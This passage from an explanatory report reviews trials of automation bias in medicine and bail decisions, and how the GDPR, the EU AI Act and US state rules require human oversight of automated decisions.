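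Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures. Some apply at the moment of decision. Users would record their own view before seeing the agent's, which would also show how often they change their minds. They could choose whether to see the AI's answer at all. At important points, the software would ask what evidence would change their mind. Other measures are meant to preserve skill and attention over months: regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and reviewers who do not benefit personally when an output passes. Measures such as breaks and rotation still work when the reviewer's judgement has already declined.

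The paper is a position paper and did not test the package. It acknowledges that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, and that monitoring how people review an AI's work is a form of workplace surveillance. A radiologist who spends one day a week reading X-rays without AI will also be slower that day and possibly less accurate. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the organisation will need her to work without the AI or to overrule it.

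One proposed check is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether reviewers catch them. This would work for a miscalculated average, but a judgement call contains no error to plant. Instead, an organisation could adapt the method of Herdağdelen and colleagues by randomising which defensible option the agent favours in a sample of decisions and recording what staff choose. If staff match the agent's preference about half the time, the agent is not influencing them. With 40 such decisions, a match rate above about 65% would be hard to explain by chance. The organisation should tell staff about the check in advance, although the warning might make them more careful than usual.

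## High-stakes decisions: what trials in medicine and courts found

Many medical decisions eventually prove right or wrong, unlike the judgement calls in the farming trial, so researchers can count the errors that each way of sharing a decision lets through. Courts are harder to study, because a judge's decision can hide the evidence of whether it was right. The arrangements differ in who acts first and who can stop an error:

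| Role of the AI | Who acts first | Who can stop an error | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The AI, or the person if they must answer before seeing its advice | The person | Wrong advice that the person accepts, and correct advice that the person rejects |
| Check | The person | The AI can object, but only a person can change the decision | Errors that leave no trace in the record, and alerts that people ignore |
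| Sorter | The AI | Whoever reads the case | Serious cases that the AI ranks as low risk |
| Sole decision-maker | The AI | Nobody, until the decision takes effect | Any error the AI makes |

None of the trials below let an AI decide a real case alone, though several estimated how well it would have done.

### An adviser that stops working

In the farming trial, analysts often gave up views they had already formed. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving their own answer before seeing the AI's protects doctors when the AI malfunctions. The 48 participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

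The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then set it to be correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the final block, they also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, a method called cognitive forcing.

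Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Since every recommendation in the last block was wrong, participants must have followed about 42% of them. Cognitive forcing did not help. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer got 52% right in that block, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. Their initial answers had not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so they were abandoning correct answers after seeing the AI's. This does not establish that forcing does harm, because with 24 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gap runs from about 2 points in favour of forcing to 27 points against it.

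Only six participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. The group that answered first lost confidence in their own initial answers faster than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the software.

They also propose two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants did worse than the AI while it was 90% accurate. After it deteriorated, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. Real failures may be subtler than a collapse within 40 cases, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of wrong answers from that of mismatched images.

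Collecting physicians' first answers may still help monitor the AI. Suppose physicians working alone are right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. Their first answers will agree with the AI in 70% of cases if it is 90% accurate, but in only 25% if it is always wrong. A hospital that tracked the agreement rate across all its physicians could spot the failure even if none of them did. This fits Schlicker and colleagues' view that hospitals and developers may be better able than busy doctors to detect malfunctions.

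Evidence is mixed on whether the person or the AI should answer first. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. This supports having clinicians judge first (cognitive forcing), but the heart-sound trial does not.

Experience partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A real product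 would probably be wrong less often, so these figures show how strongly people respond to a wrong suggestion, not how many mistakes would occur in a clinic.

### Better estimates, wrong side of the line

Advice can make estimates more accurate on average and still worsen the decisions based on them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they had the experts repeat the task with estimates from a working AI model. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds each for half of the images.

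With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But pathologists also need to know whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for a genetic test. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25%, the level required for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert moved their estimate to the AI's side of the threshold. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and created 38 new ones.

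Suppose a sample contains 20% tumour cells, and the AI influences an expert to change an estimate from 10% to 26%. The new estimate is closer to the truth, but it will lead the laboratory to run a test that the sample cannot support. The test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. A researcher who measured only the average error would count this case as an improvement.

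The paper's 7% rate of automation bias comes from the 38 new mistakes. That is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so experts must have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice they received. But no group repeated the task without AI, and some estimates close to 25% might have crossed that threshold anyway because people are inconsistent.

Participants made 19 of these mistakes with the countdown and 19 without it, but time pressure seemed to make the mistakes larger. The average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the countdown raised the weight on the AI's figure from 0.41 to 0.48 and lowered the weight on the expert's own first estimate from 0.57 to 0.50. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

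### Language models as diagnostic advisers

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises an early randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some were given a language model, and the others used their usual resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

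One explanation is that the physicians did not know how to use the model well. The trial in *From Tool to Teammate* therefore built the collaboration into the software. Each of 70 clinicians assessed a case, and the AI assessed it independently. The AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Average accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources.

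Either order therefore clearly improved on working without AI. But the AI alone scored 90%, and the collaborative groups did not differ significantly from it, so there was no sign that collaboration did better than the AI alone. Diagnostic exercises like these also favour the model, because someone has already gathered the relevant facts. With a real patient, a clinician has to decide what to ask and examine, and a model cannot correct for a symptom that nobody mentions.

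Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found only ten that qualified. They could pool just two for diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the 95% confidence interval (0.08 to 32.74) is compatible with almost any effect. Two studies that used broader scores for diagnosis and management showed a gain of 4.9 percentage points (0.7 to 9.1). The range predicted for a new setting was much wider, from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

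The review found no overall time saving. The quality of written records improved, but factual errors remained common, at roughly 26–36%. In studies that also tested the model alone, adding a clinician did not always improve the results. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* that rigorous, patient-centred evidence remains scarce.

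Doctors can also reject or ignore good advice, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment often did. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested software that looks for a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. The software identified every severe case from ultrasound measurements alone. Cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases, and their reporting changed little when they saw the software's output, with the most experienced changing least. Experience may therefore protect doctors from bad advice partly by making them less responsive to advice in general.

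Some doctors do not use the tool at all. Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026) describes a large study in British general practices, where doctors who used an AI stethoscope as intended found heart failure faster and more often. But overall diagnoses of heart failure did not rise significantly, because many doctors did not use the device consistently. A health service deciding whether to buy the stethoscope needs the overall result, since it cannot assume that its own doctors would use it more consistently.

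### An AI that checks the clinician's work

Kenyan primary care depends largely on clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gives them software called AI Consult, which reviews their notes during a visit. The clinical officer decides first, and the software can then flag possible problems with the decision.

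*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software works. When the officer finishes filling in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means the model flagged no problems. A yellow bell marks advice that the officer can choose to read. A red alert interrupts the visit, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can still disregard it.

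Penda reached this design by trial and error. An earlier version gave feedback only when officers requested it, so they used it in only about 60% of visits. The developers also tried running the check when a patient was leaving for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. A check has to come after the person has entered enough information for the AI to assess, but before they have committed to the decision.

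Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that roughly a third of visits without it contained one. But the reviewers could judge only the notes, and software that prompts people to fill in missing details will improve their notes even if patients receive the same care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

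During the study, the share of visits in the AI group that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, take this as a sign that officers were learning to avoid mistakes. The officers may also have been learning to write notes that didn't trigger red alerts.

A later trial tested whether the tool improved patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment failed within 14 days, the main outcome, in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other, so it matters that the researchers also adjusted for differences between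 clinics and officers. After adjustment, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times those without it, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

Treatment failure is a better measure than the quality of notes, but it is rare, so a modest benefit is hard to detect. A simple trial would need about 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, and more if it randomised clinicians instead of patients. This trial's analysis included about 4,700 in each. Its results make a large benefit unlikely but do not rule out a small one, which could still be worthwhile because the model cost an average of four US cents per patient.

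Experts again rated the AI group's notes higher, including the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents these ratings as a sign of better decisions. That may be right, but the trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic or antimalarial prescribing, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition.

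Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 28% of cases. The tool therefore seems to have lost much of its potential benefit after raising valid alerts, and a more accurate model would not fix that.

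Individual patients can still benefit a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credited the tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant, which she said she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and began treatment. Such cases are too rare to change the trial's average much, and a missed one may not lead to treatment failure within 14 days.

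When an AI disagrees with a decision, the case can also go to someone other than the person who made it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Three readings, counting the AI's, did better than conventional reading. This design keeps the AI from influencing the radiologists' first readings and ensures that every case it flags is reviewed. However, it adds meetings and still requires both radiologists to read every mammogram.

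### An AI that decides how many people look

The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI to reduce the number of mammogram readings by radiologists. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images. The AI thus determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, while radiologists still decided whether to call the woman back.

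Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the arrangement reduced the number of readings by 44%. Nearly nine in ten examinations must therefore have had a single reader. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%.

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, because finding more cancers does not by itself show that fewer women come to harm. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be aggressive. They also suit a trial because symptoms can reveal them whether or not a radiologist suspected cancer.

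Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They followed 105,915 women and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did, because the whole interval lies below 1.20. It did not establish a reduction, although Lund University's headline used the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases". The difference between the counts, 82 and 93, could easily be due to chance.

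Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, did rise significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. The trial calculated it from the two kinds of cancer:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between rounds in the AI group. Some of the remaining 65 would probably have turned up at a later screening. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The European position paper argues that the benefit is genuine, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. If the AI led radiologists to find dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear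 in the next round of screening.

False alarms did not increase, as 98.5% of women without cancer received a normal result in both groups. So the trial is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two for most mammograms without making screening worse, which would help health services that are short of radiologists.

The cancers most at risk of being missed are those that the software scores below 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* used past mammograms to test the version of the software in MASAI. The software gave the top score of 10 to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women who later had an interval cancer would have had one reader instead of two. A newer version raised the first figure to 94% but left the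 second unchanged, so the update improved the software only on cancers that radiologists already find.

Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, so no way of assigning readers would have caught them. For the others, the marks on the images, or the closer attention radiologists gave to high-scoring cases, may have made up for the loss of a second reader. MASAI tested the sorting and the marks together, so it cannot separate their effects. A hospital that adopted the sorting without the marks could not assume the same results.

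### Bail decisions in Dane County

A cancer can be discovered later whatever the radiologist decided, but a bail decision affects which outcomes researchers can observe. If a judge demands money before releasing someone, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved if released without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It makes a judge's error rate impossible to calculate directly, because researchers can't observe how many of the people who had to pay would have caused no trouble without that requirement.

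In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found a partial solution in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At the first hearing after an arrest, a judge there chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the person go without a deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and eight or nine facts about criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge received in a random half of 1,891 cases.

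| | Judge alone | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge and PSA disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it somewhat more often, but hardly changed how often the judge set bail. To see whether the decisions became more accurate, the researchers relied on the fact that random assignment makes the two groups alike. About the same share of each would have behaved well if released on a signature bond. So if the judge releases more of those people when the PSA is available, the share who face unnecessary bail must fall by the same amount:

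change in unnecessary bail = released and behaved well (judge alone) − released and behaved well (judge with PSA).

Suppose 70% of each group would neither offend nor miss court if released. If 55% of the group get signature bonds and behave well when the judge decides alone, and 57% do when the judge has the PSA, unnecessary bail falls from 15% to 13%. If the true share were 75%, it would fall from 20% to 18%. The change is 2 points either way, so the researchers don't need to know the true share. They can directly count the opposite mistake, releasing someone who then offends or misses court.

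The PSA made no significant difference to either kind of mistake. Nor did the judge become noticeably better at recognising when to overrule it.

It is harder to estimate how the PSA would have performed alone, because it was never used without a judge. When it recommended release but the judge set bail, we don't know what would have happened under release. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even allowing for this uncertainty, following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did, particularly for non-white defendants. The PSA was not clearly better at avoiding the opposite mistake of failing to set bail when it was needed. Recommendations from Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts about each defendant, were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

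Which system is preferable depends on how bad each mistake is. For missed court dates, the data favoured the judge if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who failed to appear. For new violent crime, the data favoured the judge even if unnecessary bail was only about a third as bad as releasing someone who then committed a violent crime. The data did not clearly favour the PSA alone at any ratio between 0.01 and 100 of how bad the two mistakes are.

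These results don't necessarily contradict Meehl's finding that statistical rules usually match or beat experts, because the trial tested a recommendation, which combines a prediction with a choice of how much risk to accept. New violent crime occurred in only 5% of cases, so any system that often sets bail will set it unnecessarily in many cases, however well it ranks defendants by risk. The county could make the formula more lenient without changing the underlying scores, which might change the result of the comparison. The trial is good evidence against handing decisions to this formula, but weaker evidence that judges predict behaviour better than statistics do.

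The researchers also looked for a rule for when to show the judge the PSA. The best simple rule they found would show it only when all three risk scores were high, and would reduce the error rate by just one percentage point. All these results come from a single county and from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases.

Effects in other courts have been similarly small. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concluded that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

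## Who must answer for the decision

Even if a later trial in Dane County found that a formula set bail more accurately than the judge, many people would still want a judge to decide. They may want someone who can be held responsible, give reasons or hear an appeal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects some of these interests. Its preamble, which the EU's Court of Justice quoted in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), provides that people subject to an automated decision should be able to obtain human intervention, express their view, receive an explanation and challenge the result.

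Some of this is possible without a person making the original decision. A prisoner could have checked Burgess's parole score factor by factor, which he could not do with a psychiatrist's impression. People can also give incomplete reasons, as the analysts in the farming trial did when they repeated the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent. But a prisoner who knows how a rule produced his score may still not know why those factors should count, and someone has to be able to defend the rule.

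An appeal needs a human reviewer who can consider facts the system left out, but the system can make the first decision alone. This arrangement helps only those who appeal. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 200 loan applicants. If 30% of them appeal and the reviewer corrects 80% of those refusals, 48 people get their loans and 152 do not.

Responsibility is the hardest of the three to provide afterwards. A company can compensate people for its software's mistakes, as it does for its employees'. But someone facing jail may think that whoever has the power to lock him up should have to face him and make the decision personally. Greater accuracy does not answer this objection, which supports having a human decision-maker only if that person really makes the decision.

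### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may hold a human operator responsible for an accident even though the operator had little control over the automated system involved. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers working in industry, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

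A column in The Observer applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber test car. The Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

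The driver was at fault, but Uber had given her a task at which people predictably become inattentive. One way to judge such cases is to ask whether a competent replacement in the same position would have prevented the harm. Participants in the heart-sound trial often followed the failing AI, so if a hospital had disciplined one of them, the next doctor would have faced the same problem.

A reviewer who can't change the result therefore does little for the person affected. That person may even be worse off than if the decision were openly automated, because the organisation can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

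### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court of Justice of the EU treats the article as a general prohibition that applies even if the person does not invoke it.

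The general rule has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. These two exceptions therefore allow an organisation to automate a decision in which a person would otherwise have to take part, as long as a person can change the result afterwards.

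The case against SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks with credit scores, tested whether the prohibition on solely automated decisions applies when a lender's staff consult a score before deciding, which would seem to exempt the lender. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

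The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its score, and the bank generally could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

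The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring. The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that the German court still had to assess whether national law contained a valid exception.

Under this test, the same score could be a decision at one bank and advice at another, depending on how the staff use it. The judge in Dane County, where EU law does not apply, disagreed with the PSA in about a quarter of the cases in which the judge saw it. That is far from refusal "in almost all cases", but the CJEU set no threshold. Agreement rates are also an imperfect guide, because an officer who examines every file carefully will often agree with an accurate score. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a hospital that calculates and uses its own score, because the court was worried about a gap in protection that arose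 when two organisations were involved.

EU lawmakers may still amend the GDPR. The European Commission proposed changes, including one to Article 22, but a draft circulating among member states in early 2026 appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the governments agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

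### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. *Article 14* of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations to the person making the decision.

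Article 14 therefore covers both autonomous systems and systems that advise people. It mainly presupposes someone who can step in, whether or not that person takes part in every decision. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can have very serious consequences.

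The organisation using the system has duties too. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly answers Elish's concern, because an employer that gives a reviewer no time or power to object may itself be breaking the law. The GDPR likewise makes the organisation that controls the data responsible for complying with its principles and being able to show that it does.

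These AI Act requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring and credit assessment. The date for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules is 2 August 2028. National Law Review includes medical devices among these products, so the later date probably applies to software like that used in the Swedish mammography trial.

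Article 14 also does not specify how many errors an overseer has to catch. Baum and Laux consider this difficult because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" and the result depends on the software, the person and the workplace together. A company could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and warn them about automation bias, and still not know whether they make the system safer. To find out, it would have to test them on cases with known errors.

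### When a doctor must make the refusal

US states have written narrower rules for particular decisions. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, amended section 1367.01 of the state's Health and Safety Code, among other provisions. It covers health insurers that use software to review requests for treatment. Software may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that the care is not medically necessary. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must decide whether it is, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

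This is an AI-in-the-loop rule for refusals. The prohibition does not mention approvals, so insurers seem free to automate those. Treating the two differently makes sense if a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money and a wrong refusal can harm a patient's health. It also saves doctors' time for the requests where they might make a difference, much as the division of photographs did.

However, a signature does not show that the doctor considered anything. In 2023, before California passed its law, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A doctor must sign each rejection in such a process, but could not read the patient's history in that time. California's requirement to consider individual circumstances gives regulators a basis for objecting, though they would need records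 of how long reviewers spend on each claim and which files they open.

Other states have adopted human-review requirements for government agencies. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) calls the frameworks in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana real progress. But he warns that review can become "procedural theater" if agencies check only that a person was present. In his own research, people came to rely more on AI that gave direct answers than on AI that supported their deliberation. When it later gave wrong answers, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. A human-review rule could therefore work when an agency adopts a system and fail a year later, even if the procedure hasn't changed.

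### Two jobs for one person

Baum and Laux distinguish a mandatory signature from effective oversight. A person who must sign is part of the process, while an overseer monitors it from outside, ready to intervene and able to reduce the risks the AI creates. Under their gate and switch test, the wording of Article 22 suggests a gate, while Article 14 calls for a switch that someone is ready to use. They conclude that a good overseer who can stop an automated system may protect people better than an official who approves every case without thinking.

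The SCHUFA ruling narrows the gap between the two articles, because the court treated the score as a decision even though a bank officer had a formal role. Article 14 also contains a gate, the second check on biometric matches. Still, the distinction is useful for an organisation writing job descriptions, because the two jobs need different information and incentives.

A loan officer may have to approve each of the AI's recommendations and also report faults in the system. Her manager may judge her by how many applications she completes, so pausing to investigate makes her look slow. If she concludes that the system has been unfair for months, she is also questioning her own approvals. Baum and Laux warn of such conflicts of interest and of automation bias. They accept that taking part in the work makes people engaged and familiar with it, but people can also lose the critical distance that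 oversight requires.

The officer also sees too few cases to detect some faults, however carefully she reviews each file. Suppose a fault raises the refusal rate for one group of applicants from 10% to 13%. If she handles 200 applications from that group in a month, she will see about 26 refusals instead of 20, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Someone who reviewed 5,000 applications from the group would see about 650 refusals instead of 500, and would have good reason to investigate.

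Baum and Laux recommend dividing oversight into layers when the person at the front line has to do both jobs. That person watches individual decisions, someone else reviews patterns across many cases, and a third person checks that the organisation follows the law. They also recommend designing the software to highlight disagreements between the officer's judgement and an independent benchmark. They do not expect either remedy to remove the conflict completely.

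Moving someone out of the decision does not guarantee independence either. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. After using it for a long time, she has learned to see danger in the patterns it flags. She can still override it, but she may miss the same patients it does. An outside reviewer who learned the work without the system would be a better check, at least for a while.

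### Justifying the system before adopting it

Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiments with Yiling Chen, has a more basic objection to relying on reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that they legitimise flawed systems. The evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight that the policies require, yet a government can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. Agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility for harms the algorithm causes.

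Green proposes moving the main safeguard to before a system is adopted. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the system without approval.

In Dane County, the PSA would easily satisfy a rule that only required human oversight, because a judge makes every decision. Green's rule would require the county to explain why it wanted a recommendation that had not clearly improved the judge's decisions. The county might argue that the PSA saves time or makes decisions more consistent, but it would have to produce evidence.

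Defenders of oversight rules can reply that governments should do both, as the AI Act partly does. Article 14 is aimed especially at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, so human oversight is not supposed to excuse a bad system. But an important part of Green's proposal is that the public must approve a system before an agency uses it, and the Act does not generally require this.

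A second reply is that Green is too pessimistic about reviewers. The Dane County judge and the radiologists both did better than the software in some respects, so removing them would have made some decisions worse. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency could submit such results as evidence that its reviewers help. The disagreement is then mostly about the burden of proof. Most oversight rules leave critics to show that review has failed, while Green would require the agency to show beforehand that it works.

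The more serious difficulty is that a justification can go out of date. An agency might prove that its system works and find two years later that the population has changed or an update has introduced a fault. Someone needs the authority to suspend the system, however thorough the original approval was. Prior approval is also slow, and the existing process may be worse than the one awaiting approval. If officials already make many mistakes, those mistakes will keep harming people during a year of deliberation. An agency could limit this harm by running a small trial during the review, with a fixed end date so that the trial does not become adoption without approval.

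### The person whom the decision affects

Most of these proposals concern the official, doctor or manager who uses the AI. Research on human control usually examines whether a judge or recruiter exercises sound judgement with AI support. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that the central question should be whether the person subject to that judgement can still understand, question and reshape the decision.

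Human oversight can work well even when the people affected have no way to check the decision. A loan officer might examine each score carefully, overrule it when she should and make few mistakes, while applicants never learn that a score existed. Her work would pass every test of human oversight, but applicants with errors in their files would have no way to find them.

Ji also finds the usual remedy for affected people too narrow. Researchers who study "recourse" look for changes that would reverse an unfavourable result, such as paying off a debt to qualify for a loan. This helps someone who knows what she wants. But it takes the system's target as given, and Ji is concerned with how AI shapes people's ideas of what is worth pursuing. A student whom a system rates as a poor fit for medicine might receive accurate advice on improving her score, or she might stop considering medicine at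 all, in which case she would have no refusal to appeal against.

Ji's argument is philosophical, and it applies better to choices of career or education than to reading a mammogram, where patient and doctor usually want the same thing. It also leaves open how much say the affected person should have. A defendant should be able to correct his criminal record, but few people would let him choose the formula that estimates his risk.

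European law already gives affected people some of what Ji wants. Under the GDPR, someone subject to a solely automated decision can request meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 26 of the AI Act will go further in one respect by requiring organisations that use the listed high-risk systems to inform people even when the AI only assists with a decision. But a notice helps little if the recipient cannot find out what to correct or whom to contact. OQ, for example, knew her score but could not learn how SCHUFA had weighted the facts behind it.

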